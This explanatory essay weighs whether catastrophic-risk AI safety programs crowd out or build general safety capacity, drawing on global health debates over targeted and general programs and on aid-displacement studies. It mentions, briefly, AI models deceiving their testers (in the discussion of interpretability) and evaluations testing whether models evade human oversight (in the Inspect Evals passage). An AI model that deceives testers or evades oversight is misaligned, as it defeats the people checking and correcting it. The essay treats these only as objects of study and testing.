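# Do programs against catastrophic AI risk crowd out or build general AI safety capacity?

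## What are targeted and general programs, in health and in AI?

AI safety work covers harms of very different scale. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or a comparable disaster through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Everyday AI harms already happen at ordinary scale, as when a hiring tool marks down women, a scammer clones a daughter's voice, a schoolboy makes sexual deepfakes of a classmate, or a company leaks what its users told a chatbot. "Everyday" refers only to scale, and the harm may be grave for the person who suffers it. In recent years governments, foundations and AI companies have set up institutes, grants and tests specifically for catastrophic risk, and people in the field disagree about how this affects work on other harms.

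AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks deserve attention, but objects that longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) and effective altruism (a movement for doing the most good with limited means) "receive outsized resources". A counterargument is that work on catastrophic risk shares tools with work on harms such as discrimination. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, gives an example. An auditor who sees only a model's answers may miss both deception of its testers and discrimination that depends on how the model reaches its answers. Interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, is relevant to both problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't champion the catastrophic-risk field, and they regret that it tends to treat bias and privacy as marginal. But if they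 are right about the overlap, funding work on one kind of harm also helps address the other.

People in global health have had a similar debate about programs for single diseases since the 1950s, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from it.

### Targeted, general and diagonal

A targeted program has its own budget and goals for one problem. Health workers call it "vertical". The standard example is the smallpox campaign of the World Health Organization (WHO), in which a specialized service with its own staff and a ten-year plan targeted one virus. C. L. Gonzalez, whose 1965 WHO paper became the classic statement of the choice between targeted and general programs, wrote of "single-purpose machinery". Mills's *Mass campaigns versus general health services* quoted the passage forty years later.

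A general program, called "horizontal" in health, funds the staff, facilities and institutions that address many problems. In a network of rural clinics, for example, nurses see anyone who comes in, whether for malaria, a broken arm or a pregnancy, and the clinics remain after any one disease is gone.

A diagonal program is a targeted program that deliberately strengthens general services in order to reach its own goal. Julio Frenk and Jaime Sepúlveda introduced the term, and Ooms, Van Damme and colleagues (2008), in *The 'diagonal' approach to Global Fund financing*, summarize the approach as disease-specific results through improved health systems. For example, programs that keep mothers from passing HIV to their babies depend on ordinary maternity care. The woman has to come to an antenatal clinic, take a test, get the result, take the drugs, give birth with a skilled attendant and bring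 the baby back for testing. If maternity care fails at any of these steps, the HIV program fails too. Mutabazi, Zarowsky and Trottier (2017), in *The impact of programs for prevention of mother-to-child transmission of HIV*, report that these programs began as stand-alone services with outside money and gradually moved into maternal and child health care. The international framework for them took a diagonal approach when it came to list staff, supply chains and information systems among its priorities.

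Intent matters in that definition. A targeted program can help or damage general services without anyone having planned it. Such unplanned effects outside the program's target are spillovers, and even beneficial ones don't make the program diagonal.

People use the labels loosely. The Center for Global Development's *Should All Vertical Programs Just Lie Down?* (2007) notes that "vertical" has meant different things to different people, such as donor-driven, centralized, target-driven, or equipped with separate accounts and information systems. A program can have some of these features without the others. Smallpox eradication had its own money and specialists, yet it relied on ordinary health centers and hospitals to report cases weekly. Budget and goals are a clearer test, and by that test smallpox eradication was a targeted program.

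### The health dispute, from malaria to PEPFAR

WHO's director-general warned in 1951, in a report that Mills quotes, that many eradication campaigns would have "only temporary effects" unless permanent health services followed them. Four years later WHO set out to eradicate malaria, chiefly by spraying houses with DDT. The campaign cost more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975, according to *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013). D. A. Henderson, who later ran the smallpox campaign, describes a malaria service entirely separate from the rest of medicine, whose national chiefs bypassed the health ministries and reported to heads of state. It usually paid somewhat more than the basic health services, so it could recruit some of their best staff, and general services suffered. This is an early version of the crowding-out charge, but it rests on the recollection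 of a man who ran a competing program, and he doesn't say how many staff moved.

The malaria campaign cleared the disease from many parts of the world, but WHO abandoned the goal of global eradication in 1969. *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS* recounts that the gains did not last in places without well-developed public health infrastructure. Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011) concluded in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* that future campaigns should work through the national health infrastructure for their results to last. The targeted program drew on general health services for staff, and then needed those services to maintain its gains.

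Many had lost faith in eradication by 1966, when WHO's member states debated a smallpox campaign. It needed 58 votes and got 60. The campaign succeeded, and the last natural case appeared in Somalia in October 1977. Henderson credits it with lasting by-products, including the international childhood immunization program that began in 1974 and a weekly epidemiological report in Brazil that continued after smallpox was gone. But Birn argues in *Small(pox) success?* that the poor countries where smallpox persisted paid about two thirds of the campaign's cost, and that the celebrated cost-benefit figures leave out what that money could otherwise have done for housing, nutrition or clinics.

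Less than a year after that last case, delegates from 134 governments met at Alma-Ata, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and favored general services. Their 1978 declaration called for primary health care, meaning basic treatment close to home along with vaccination, clean water, food and health education. The slogan was "Health for All by the Year 2000". Cueto (2004), who traced the history through WHO's archives, notes that the declaration came without significant resources for training auxiliary staff or building health centers.

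Walsh and Warren replied in 1979 with *Selective Primary Health Care*, which called the Alma-Ata goal "above reproach" but unattainable because of its cost and the number of trained people it required. As an interim measure, they proposed a short list of services for small children and women of childbearing age: measles and diphtheria-pertussis-tetanus vaccination, tetanus shots in pregnancy, encouragement to breastfeed, an antimalarial drug for feverish children, and rehydration packets for diarrhea. They estimated that this would cost 25 cents per person a year, or $200 to $250 for each infant or child death averted. Their median figures for basic primary care delivered by village health workers were $2 per person and $700 per infant death averted.

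The two sets of numbers are of different kinds, so the comparison is not decisive. The $700 came from projects that people had run, and the estimates behind it ranged from $144 to $20,000. The figure for the selective package was a projection for a model region in Africa with half a million people, since, as Walsh and Warren acknowledged, nobody had yet tried such a program. They also counted only deaths averted, which leaves out most of a clinic's everyday work.

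UNICEF adopted the selective approach in the 1980s and narrowed it to four measures: growth monitoring, oral rehydration, breastfeeding and immunization. According to Cueto, their clear targets and quick results made it easier to raise money. Kenneth Newell, one of the architects of primary health care at WHO, called the selective approach a "counter-revolution". Dunavan and Rosenthal (2017), in *The Way We Were*, quote Walsh calling the tension between the two approaches "overstated", since programs built on medicines and vaccines also train health workers and improve disease surveillance.

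Primary health care struggled in the 1980s, but it is hard to blame targeted programs for this. WHO's director-general, Halfdan Mahler, had feared that the success against smallpox would lead governments to launch more eradication campaigns. Birn thinks he overstated the danger, and that the economic crisis of the early 1980s and the political shift in Western countries did far more to obstruct primary care. The same outside cause can weaken general services and help targeted programs thrive.

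Ooms and colleagues estimate that foreign aid for health grew from $2 billion in 1990 to $12 billion in 2004. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, began in 2000, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002, and PEPFAR, the United States' program against HIV/AIDS abroad, in 2003. Balabanova, McKee and colleagues (2010) report in *What can global health institutions do to help strengthen health systems* that weak health systems still often kept countries from spending the new money well. Mills complained that disease programs were all competing for the same scarce staff, and that after forty years hardly anyone had measured the effects. A 2001 review had found very few empirical studies and many opinion pieces.

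### Sorting the AI programs

Scale separates the two kinds of AI harm better than the usual labels, "long-term" and "near-term". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, while a failure to control AI could do significant harm within a decade. The division by scale isn't always sharp, because the same hacking skills can be used to steal one company's customer list or to black out a country.

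Some AI programs are easy to classify. A team that tests whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon is a targeted program, because its specialists and budget are devoted to that one problem. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that did harm or nearly did, is general. It covers car crashes, wrongful arrests and deepfakes, and researchers and regulators can search it for whatever they are working on. Incident reporting can also be more targeted. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models set up a channel only for "critical safety incidents", which is much closer to counting smallpox cases than to keeping a hospital's records.

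The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, is harder to classify. It has a budget and one broad problem, so on a strict reading it is a vertical program. But it is permanent, it wasn't founded with AI in mind, and its powers apply whether a manager or software rejected the applicant. For AI policy, it is therefore part of general capacity, meaning the staff, tools, data, legal powers and institutions that people can use against many different harms, even though it is a specialist within government as a whole. The classification depends on the range of problems being considered, so anyone who claims that general capacity has shrunk should state that range.

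Work on catastrophic risks and work on everyday harms can each be targeted or general. A grant for software that detects sexual deepfakes is as targeted as any malaria campaign. A law that let inspectors examine any AI model before release would be general, even if parliament passed it because of fears about catastrophe.

Fraud and child sexual abuse material don't fit neatly into the division between everyday and catastrophic harm. They happen constantly, to one victim or one family at a time, but they are also serious crimes that police and security agencies routinely handle. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, it named fraud and child sexual abuse alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as risks for the institute to study. The salary of an engineer who builds tests for all of these risks would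 be hard to assign to either a catastrophic or an everyday budget.

The methods also overlap. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe safety evaluations that check whether a model will produce hate speech and others that check whether it will give instructions for making dangerous chemicals. They also describe developers searching training data for hateful content and for dangerous technical information in much the same way. Such test software could become shared infrastructure that one program pays for and others use. Whether it does depends on practical matters such as who may run it and whether a regulator employs anyone who knows how.

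### Three questions that get run together

Disputes about catastrophic AI risk mix up whether the risk is real, whether it deserves priority over everyday harms, and whether work on it reduces other work. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) combines all three questions in one sentence of its summary: highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but more urgent harms should come first, "especially as researchers face more limited resources".

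How likely an AI catastrophe is and whether preparing for one crowds out other safety work are separate questions. Someone who thinks catastrophe likely may still find that preparing for it has taken a consumer agency's best engineers, and may even think that was worth it. A person who regards the whole risk as fantasy may discover that a laboratory set up to study it has exposed a fraud tool. Bristow and colleagues trace the disagreement over whether resources are zero-sum to a deeper one about how likely uncontrollable AI is. That is a plausible account of how people form their opinions, but people who disagree about the risk can still check for crowding out by looking at budgets and staff lists.

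Even in health, where nobody at Alma-Ata doubted that malaria killed people, the debate confused priority with crowding out. The Center for Global Development's 2007 post asked whether critics of vertical programs really objected to their form, or to "too much" money for AIDS next to other needs. Crowding out means that general capacity is lower than it would have been without the targeted program. A lopsided budget may be unwise or unfair without having that effect. The word "outsized" in AlgorithmWatch's complaint could refer to either problem, since one field can receive more than its share while the other's funding holds steady or even grows.

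The comparison, then, is with a world in which the targeted program never existed, which nobody can observe. The Center for Global Development suspected that health would have received less money in that world. Donors respond to particular diseases and to pictures of the people they have helped, so the alternative to vertical programs might have been "no money at all". The post gave no figures to support this judgment. If donors to AI safety behave the same way, a philanthropist who loses interest in catastrophic risk may well move the money to a cause outside AI, such as mosquito nets, rather than to a digital-rights group.

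## How could a targeted program weaken or strengthen general capacity?

A targeted program might take more than money from general services. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarizes the critics' charge as a diversion of "talent, funding, and attention" from harms that people already suffer. Defenders tend to point to a fourth channel, shared infrastructure such as laboratories, test software and reporting systems. Each of the four channels can strengthen or weaken general capacity, and one program can strengthen it through one channel while weakening it through another.

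### Money

A targeted program can cost general services money without anyone deciding to cut them. Suppose foreign donors start paying for AIDS clinics. The finance ministry sees that health now has wealthy donors and spends its next budget increase on roads. The district hospital's budget stays flat, and when two nurses retire, nobody replaces them. A foundation with a fixed annual budget can cause the same loss faster by approving a grant for a targeted program and turning down one for general services.

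But the program may also pay the hospital for rooms and staff time, which helps keep the other wards open, or it may reduce the hospital's workload. *XVII International AIDS Conference*, a report on the 2008 meeting, says that Michel Kazatchkine, then head of the Global Fund, argued that HIV money relieved the pressure of HIV patients on the wards, "allowing hospitals to become hospitals again". He was defending his own fund, so his claim only describes how this relief could work and doesn't measure it.

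A targeted program may also attract money that general services would never have received. In a 2007 post, the Center for Global Development suspected this was true of disease-specific aid. It also suggested that if donors gave the same amount without restrictions, domestic politics might direct the money to expensive services for families well above the poverty line, leaving village clinics no better off.

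Economists can use disasters, which give people a sudden new reason to donate, to test whether the total amount people give is fixed. *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2020) studied the 327 fatal US tornadoes between 2002 and 2017, using tax records from areas in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path, where people had heard the news but had not been hit. Total giving in those areas rose by about $2 million for each death, and charities based there showed no significant loss of donations.

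So total giving was not fixed, at least among households that itemize their tax deductions, which are richer than average and account for most of the money given. But tornadoes attract donations unusually well, and foundation boards make decisions differently from households. Deryugina and Marx themselves cite a review that calls the evidence on this question "decidedly mixed".

Measuring a program's effects over too short a period can also mislead. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) found that major fundraising appeals raised total donations, and that people also gave to other charities sooner than they otherwise would have, then gave those charities less later. Whether the appeals seemed to help or hurt other charities would therefore have depended on which weeks were measured.

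### People

A hypothetical country has 100 engineers who know how to test AI models, all working for agencies that deal with everyday harms. A new institute for catastrophic risk offers better pay and hires 20 of them. If the supply of engineers is fixed, the agencies are left with 80 and can't replace the others at any salary they can afford. If supply is elastic, meaning that it grows in response to demand, the new jobs might attract students, and universities might train 30 engineers who would otherwise have done something else. With 20 engineers at the institute, the agencies would then have 110. If the universities trained only 10, the agencies would have 90. In the first year, before anyone has graduated, the agencies would have 80 in every case.

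The best-documented example of elastic supply comes from migration. Between 2000 and 2006 the United States issued more visas to foreign nurses, and 26,835 nurses left the Philippines for American hospitals. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that 113,775 Filipinos qualified as nurses over the same years. Most of them never left the country. Some would have trained anyway, but enrollment in nursing courses rose and fell with the number of visas, which is hard to explain unless the prospect of a job abroad was drawing people in.

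This worked because private colleges in the Philippines could open nursing programs quickly. Where training is slow, the losses come first. When Eastern European countries joined the EU and graduates moved west, labor costs at home rose by 7% and productivity fell by 6%, according to a study that Batista and colleagues review. These effects faded as firms adjusted. A targeted program that hires from a small pool could likewise weaken general capacity for a few years but not after ten, so estimates of its effect would depend on when they were made.

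A program can also take up general staff's time without hiring them. Cavalli, Bamba and colleagues (2010), in *Interactions between Global Health Initiatives and Country Health Systems*, followed a 2007 campaign in Mali that gave whole communities drugs against five tropical diseases. Volunteers handed out the pills, but nurses had to train and supervise them. This took the head nurse of each health center away for more than ten working days, usually without a replacement. A researcher who observed 16 centers during the campaign found that most had cut back or stopped routine care. The team had deliberately picked two districts that worked reasonably well, so they weren't blaming the campaign for problems at clinics that were already failing. They watched for only two weeks, however, so they could document an interruption but not lasting harm.

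Pay gave the nurses a reason to cooperate. The campaign's allowances came to nearly half a nurse's monthly salary and about four fifths of a district medical officer's, while routine work earned nothing extra. Some officials thought the money helped keep staff in their posts, while others thought it drew them away from their patients. The Center for Global Development's *Diagonal Health Care* (2008) called it an open question whether higher pay in disease programs undermines the services around them.

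### Attention

If a frightening new risk takes up a minister's limited time, a data privacy bill waits and the agency that was to enforce it gets no funding, so a year later there is less general capacity than there would have been. Alarm can also strengthen general capacity by getting officials interested in AI. An official who first took an interest because of bioweapons may later discover that nobody handles complaints about hiring software.

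*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) used the pandemic to test whether people have a limited stock of concern. It tracked attention to several threats in the United States, Italy and China through surveys, news coverage and Twitter. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Attention, like the pool of engineers, therefore looks more fixed than money does. However, COVID-19 was an extreme case, and people who are still worried about a problem can presumably turn their attention back to it.

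A targeted program can take up the attention of an office or clinic with paperwork. The Mali campaign introduced more than two dozen new forms, and health centers had to process village figures every day on a timetable that followed the donor's instructions. The campaign also narrowed what staff noticed. Children with visible abscesses and injuries stood in line for preventive drugs, and staff did not identify these problems for treatment.

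### Shared infrastructure

A rushed targeted program often sets up its own supply system. The Mali campaign hired special trucks, and some of the drugs it handed out to everyone were unavailable to patients who came to a clinic with the disease. A separate supply system adds nothing to general capacity, and it loses economies of scope, the savings from offering several services through the same building, vehicles and staff.

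*System-wide investments generate health and enhance HIV, TB and malaria control* (Mangal, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much a targeted program's supply line could help if others could use it. The paper simulates Malawi's health system, where HIV supplies are in stock more reliably than supplies in general. Making all other supplies as reliable as those for HIV reduced the years of healthy life lost between 2025 and 2035 by about 10%. Expanding the HIV, tuberculosis and malaria programs alone reduced them by about 5%. With more health workers and better-stocked clinics, the disease programs prevented another 30,500 deaths from HIV/AIDS. These are simulated results, and the cost estimates leave out program management, which might be expensive when merging two supply systems.

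Several programs can use the same software, because one user's copy takes nothing from anyone else. UK AISI worked with two outside organizations to create *Inspect Evals*, a public library of tests for language models. It includes 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and tests of whether a model will try to get around human oversight. It also has tests for racial and gender stereotypes and for willingness to help with harassment and fraud.

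An institute best known for work on severe risks paid for the Inspect testing framework, and a group concerned with everyday harms could use it without building its own. *AVID Announces the Inspect AI connector, contributes Bias Benchmarks* (Majumdar and Raj) describes how AVID, which collects evidence of failures in AI systems, added two tests for social bias to the framework's library and now publishes their results in its own database. But the two tests AVID added are the only ones listed under bias among the library's more than 90.

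The software also needs maintenance. Arcadia Impact, which maintains the library under contract to UK AISI, asked in 2025 for funding to go from 1.5 full-time staff to 3. It got enough for 1.2 because of budget limits and a new tax requirement, according to *Inspect Evals*, its appeal for $50,000. Individual AI safety grantmakers then helped to fund that appeal. The code is free to copy, but engineers' time is scarce. If they run short of it, a broken bias test may have to wait until they have dealt with larger users' urgent requests.

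### Adding up the gains and losses

A simple formula puts the channels together:

**net effect = (s − d) × T**

Here T is the amount spent on the targeted program, and s and d are the general capacity gained and lost for each unit spent. Besides displacement, which counts only money, d includes the loss of the engineer who left and the nurse who was away for two weeks.

In a hypothetical example, a government spends $100 million on an institute that tests AI models for catastrophic risks. If the institute publishes its software and trains outsiders, each dollar might give other agencies 30 cents' worth of tools and skills and cost them 10 cents' worth of grants and staff. Those agencies would gain (0.30 − 0.10) × $100 million, or $20 million. If the institute instead keeps its software secret and hires mostly from those agencies, each dollar might give them only 5 cents' worth of tools and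 skills and cost them 25 cents' worth of grants and staff. The net effect would then be (0.05 − 0.25) × $100 million, a loss of $20 million.

Only the secretive institute crowds out general capacity on balance, although the agencies also lose $10 million worth of grants and staff to the open one. Even an accurate count of those losses would, on its own, wrongly suggest that the open institute reduces total capacity. Counting only the secretive institute's $5 million in benefits would wrongly suggest that it adds to the total.

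The formula makes it easy to count the same loss twice, once as a cut in an agency's grant and again as the engineer the grant would have paid. It also treats every kind of capacity as interchangeable, but better test software is no use to an agency that has lost the lawyers who would act on the results.

The same program can also have different values of s and d in different places. Two of the 16 health centers in Mali kept their ordinary consultations and vaccinations going throughout the campaign and also benefited from it. At one, the nurse passed the training on to colleagues. At the other, the nurse used the volunteers' training session to talk about other health problems. Both centers were fully staffed and led by a nurse who had been there for more than five years. Although the campaign's rules and allowances were the same everywhere, s was probably higher than d at these two centers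 and lower at many of the others.

### Why a falling share does not prove crowding out

Critics often cite the share of money that goes to each kind of work because shares are easy to find, but they can be badly misleading. Suppose (again with invented figures) that general funding rises from $40 million to $60 million while targeted funding rises from $10 million to $140 million. General funding has grown by half, even though its share of the total has fallen from 80% to 30%.

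Whether the targeted program crowded anything out depends on what general funding would have been without it, which general work's 30% share of funding doesn't show. If general funding would have reached $70 million instead of the actual $60 million, the loss is $10 million, or about 8 cents for each of the $130 million in added targeted dollars. The program would then have to produce more than 8 cents' worth of general capacity per added dollar for a net gain. If general funding would have reached only $50 million, because alarm about catastrophe also increased funding for work on everyday harms, the program has added $10 million.

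*Global Health Actors Claim To Support Health System Strengthening* reports that in 2005 PEPFAR, the Global Fund and a World Bank program provided $167 million for AIDS in Uganda, while the health ministry's entire budget was $112 million. This comparison does not show whether the ministry's budget was rising or falling. The article also reports that the ministry had to outsource key management functions for these programs, which is closer to evidence about capacity.

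### Why the cause is hard to establish

If clinics are worse in districts with a large AIDS program, the program may have weakened them, or the epidemic may have. Donors send AIDS money where the epidemic is worst, and a bad epidemic overwhelms clinics with or without donors. Batista and colleagues describe the same problem in migration research, where poor health care may drive doctors out of a country instead of resulting from their departure, and political instability may cause both.

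Budgets that rise together can also hide a loss. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, governments and companies paid more attention to all kinds of AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses this to rebut the claim that talk of catastrophe drives investment in AI, since ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. The same reasoning applies to evidence on the paper's own side. If funding for everyday harms kept growing while funding for catastrophic risk took off, ChatGPT may have raised both, and the everyday funding might have grown faster without the rise in catastrophic risk funding.

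Researchers try to get around this with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that got a program with the change in places that did not. Suppose childhood vaccination rises from 50% to 60% in districts with a new HIV program, and from 55% to 70% over the same years in districts without it. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the program appears to have raised vaccination by 10 percentage points. But the districts without it gained 15 points, so researchers using difference-in-differences would estimate that vaccination in the program districts rose 5 points less than it would have without the program.

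The method assumes that the two groups, even if they started out different, would have changed by the same amount without the program. This assumption is known as parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the program began, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it. Staff who move between districts cause another problem. If the HIV program hires nurses from the comparison districts, vaccination drops there, and that harm makes the program look better by comparison.

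The method also needs places without the program for comparison. Health researchers can often find dozens of them, but when a country sets up one national AI institute, no part of the country is left without the program.

*The unintended consequences of vertical health programs on health systems* (2026) reviewed 50 studies from 2000 to 2025. It found reports of skewed staffing and depleted budgets for other services, but also of stronger disease surveillance and better coordination. Most evaluations tracked only the disease the program targeted, so other side effects may have gone unrecorded.

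## Did money for single diseases replace other health money?

Records of spending are better than records of staff time or attention, so researchers can estimate displacement, the amount by which other spending falls for each unit of targeted spending. Donors can cause it by taking money for AIDS from their own grants for clinics, and finance ministries can cause it by trimming health budgets as the aid arrives. Donors' accounts show only the first kind.

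### Donors moving aid between causes

In *Has donor prioritization of HIV/AIDS displaced aid for other health issues?* (2008), the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman compared donor funding from 1992 to 2005 for HIV/AIDS, population programs such as family planning, the control of other infectious diseases, and the general development of health services. He used figures that donor governments report to the OECD. HIV's share grew rapidly while aid for population programs stagnated. But total aid for health and population quadrupled, which allowed funding for some other causes to grow as well. Shiffman concluded that HIV/AIDS funding was probably displacing aid for other causes, but that the growth in total aid had lessened the effect.

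Totals like these can show whether a cause lost money, but not why. Aid for family planning might have stagnated even without AIDS funding, because birth rates were falling or because of abortion politics in Washington.

Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, compared countries to better judge whether HIV aid causes cuts in other health aid. If HIV aid to Zambia jumps one year while HIV aid to Nepal stays flat, and donors are moving money between causes within each country, Zambia's malaria aid should fall relative to Nepal's. In the working-paper version, which covers 44 countries from 1991 to 2007, they found that a 1% rise in a country's HIV aid went with a 0.09% fall in its aid for the general health sector. This effect is small, since a doubling of HIV aid would go with a fall of about 6% in general health aid.

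For malaria, they report that a 1% rise in HIV aid reduced a country's malaria aid by 11% the following year. The 11% figure can't be right. At that rate, doubling HIV aid would eliminate more than 99% of malaria aid, but HIV aid more than doubled in much of Africa in those years and malaria programs continued. HIV aid may still have reduced malaria aid, since the effect remained negative when they controlled for how common each disease was.

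Aid for tuberculosis did not fall. Lordan and colleagues think donors treated HIV and tuberculosis as a joint problem, because people with HIV are much more likely to develop active tuberculosis. They also found no displacement in countries where no more than 1% of adults had HIV, so donors don't seem to have been favoring a fashionable disease regardless of need.

However, their method filters out anything that changed for all countries in the same year. This removes the effects of events such as a global recession, but it would also hide a decision in Washington or London to pay for AIDS drugs by spending less on clinics everywhere. Shiffman's totals would reflect such a decision, but not the reason for it.

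Parikh and Rivera (2024), in *The troubling hidden trend in health aid*, report that health aid surged during the COVID-19 pandemic, but that aid excluding COVID-19 money fell to a 13-year low in 2021. They conclude that donors mostly reshuffled their budgets. This sudden change is stronger evidence of replacement than the slow divergence between HIV and family planning funding, although the pandemic also strained donors' own finances and might have reduced other aid anyway.

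### Governments cutting their own budgets

The best-known estimate of how recipient governments respond to health aid comes from *Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010), which studied 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. It estimated that for every dollar of health aid given to a government, the government spent between 43 cents and $1.14 less of its own money on health. The model's direct estimates were 43 and 46 cents, depending on whose spending data was used. The figures above a dollar came from correcting for the model's tendency to understate effects.

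At the low end of that range, 43 cents, a dollar of aid still adds 57 cents to health spending, but at the high end, $1.14, total health spending in the country is 14 cents lower than it would have been without the aid.

By contrast, each dollar of aid to charities and other groups outside government was associated with an increase of 58 cents to $1.72 in the government's own health spending. Lu and colleagues had no explanation for this. A finance ministry may not notice money that goes straight to a charity, but that would explain unchanged spending, not an increase. Perhaps the aid didn't cause the increase, and charities expand in countries where the government is already investing in health.

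David Roodman, who had written a popular program for the paper's statistical method, raised the same doubt about the main result in the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012). ("Fungibility" is the economists' word for how easily a government can shift aid to other uses.) Aid may lead governments to spend less, but governments that spend little may also attract more aid. Lu and colleagues had tried to separate the two effects by using past figures to isolate changes in aid that current budgets could not have caused. A standard test checks whether the past figures suit this purpose, but the test becomes weak when researchers use too many past figures. When Roodman used fewer, the analysis began to fail the test. He disputed that the paper had shown why aid and domestic spending moved in opposite directions, but did not dispute that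 they did.

In May 2012, two Stanford physicians, Batniji and Bendavid, published a separate criticism, arguing that a small number of extreme or doubtful data points had produced the result. They withdrew the essay that June in *Retraction* (2012) because they had meant to control for lasting differences between countries but had run a model that didn't. After correcting the mistake, they found an effect of about the same size as Lu and colleagues had. In *The Health Aid Fungibility Debate* (Center for Global Development, 2012), Roodman had already identified the problem. In the essay's own table, dropping the doubtful data barely changed the estimates from the original method, while switching to the new method changed them a lot.

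The quality of the data is still a real problem. The World Health Organization's figures for government health spending, which Lu and colleagues used, were missing for 44% of the country-years in low-income countries, so the team had to estimate them. The International Monetary Fund's figures often disagreed. Between 1995 and 2006, governments in low-income sub-Saharan Africa raised their own health spending by 132% according to one source and 242% according to the other. (Either way their spending was growing, so displacement there would mostly have meant slower growth, not actual cuts.)

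Lu and colleagues' method can also make it look as though a government cut its own health spending when it didn't. Governments rarely report what they spend from their own taxes, so the researchers took total government health spending and subtracted the aid that donors said they had given to the government. If a ministry's accounts show $100 million in health spending and donors report giving it $20 million, the subtraction gives $80 million in domestic spending. But if only $10 million of that aid passed through the ministry's accounts, the true figure is $90 million, and the government wrongly appears to have cut $10 million.

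The economist Nicolas Van de Sijpe made a version of this criticism. Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon responded in *The fungibility of health aid*, adding 23 countries and four years of data and using two methods designed to deal with the measurement error. They still found substantial displacement. But Dieleman and Hanlon worked at the institute that had produced most of the original paper, so this was not a fully independent check.

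### Later estimates

All of this work assumed that a fall in aid has the opposite effect of a rise of the same size. Dieleman and Hanlon (2013) estimated the two effects separately in *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure*. Using 16 years of data from 119 countries, they estimated that a government cuts its own health spending by 62 cents when the aid it receives rises by a dollar, but they found no detectable response when aid falls by a dollar.

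If that is right, temporary aid can leave a health ministry worse off than no aid. If a donor gave a government an extra $10 million a year for five years, the government would cut its own health budget by $6.2 million a year when the aid began and not restore it when the aid ended. But the estimates are uncertain, and the 90% confidence interval for the cut runs from 15 cents to $1.09 per extra dollar of aid. The study did not find that governments restore their budgets when aid falls, but the interval for that response is wide enough to include a government restoring all 62 cents.

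The newest estimate is from *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026), which covers 105 countries from 2005 to 2019 and takes precautions against the problem Roodman identified. A 1% increase in health aid through the government was associated with a 0.026% decrease in the government's own health spending the next year, with both measured relative to the size of the economy. Aid outside the government had no such association. Federspiel and Borghi call the displacement modest and considerably lower than in earlier studies.

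The effect looks larger in dollars. In the sample, health aid through governments averaged 0.36% of GDP and governments' own health spending averaged 2.2%. At those averages, a 0.026% fall in government spending is roughly 16 cents for each dollar of aid. In the model, about 69% of any change in a government's spending persists into the following year, so the loss would grow to around 50 cents if the aid continued. These conversions are crude. Where aid equaled the government's own health spending, the same percentages would mean a loss of about 3 cents per dollar at first and 9 cents eventually.

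The result is also fragile. It barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared when Federspiel and Borghi measured the money per person instead of relative to GDP. They did find that aid of both kinds was associated with lower out-of-pocket payments by patients, which is also displacement, though of a kind few donors would object to.

An average can also hide differences between governments. In *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (2013), an essay written after the retraction, Batniji and Bendavid point out that some countries in the original data spent more of their own money as aid rose. They also cite an in-depth study of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand, which suggested that those governments increased their own HIV spending in response to donors' HIV money.

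Donors can encourage this by making their grants conditional. One donor interviewed for *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal* required the government to contribute at least 25% of what the donor gave. But a government can meet such a condition with money taken from another part of the health budget. Senegalese officials disagreed about whether aid reduced what the state spent on health.

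Displaced money may still be well spent. A finance ministry that shifts money from health to a water treatment plant may save lives on balance. Batniji and Bendavid note that American state and local governments also divert between 10 and 75 cents of each dollar they receive in grants from higher levels of government. But *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, 2013), which defends the original finding, concedes that there is "no meaningful knowledge" of where the displaced health money goes.

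### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Health aid fell by 21% in 2025, according to an estimate reported by Think Global Health (2025), mainly because the United States cut its contribution by 67%, or more than $9 billion. The cuts hit programs for single diseases very hard. If those programs had been taking money from general health care, some of that money might have returned to general care after the cuts.

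On balance, money for single diseases did not replace other health money. The OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) projects that rich countries' direct aid for health will fall by 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026, a loss of $5 billion to $8 billion. The largest cut in dollars is to population and reproductive health, which includes HIV. The next largest cut, to general health, is less than a tenth the size, so general health's share of the aid could rise even as its funding falls. The projected cuts are 60% for malaria and 57% for tuberculosis.

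The money doesn't seem to have moved to international organizations either, since the OECD projects a third year of falling contributions to them. It also projects that total aid will fall by 6.9% in 2026. Most of the money cut from disease programs therefore seems to have left health aid, and much of it may have left foreign aid altogether. The projections don't show what each donor government did with its savings.

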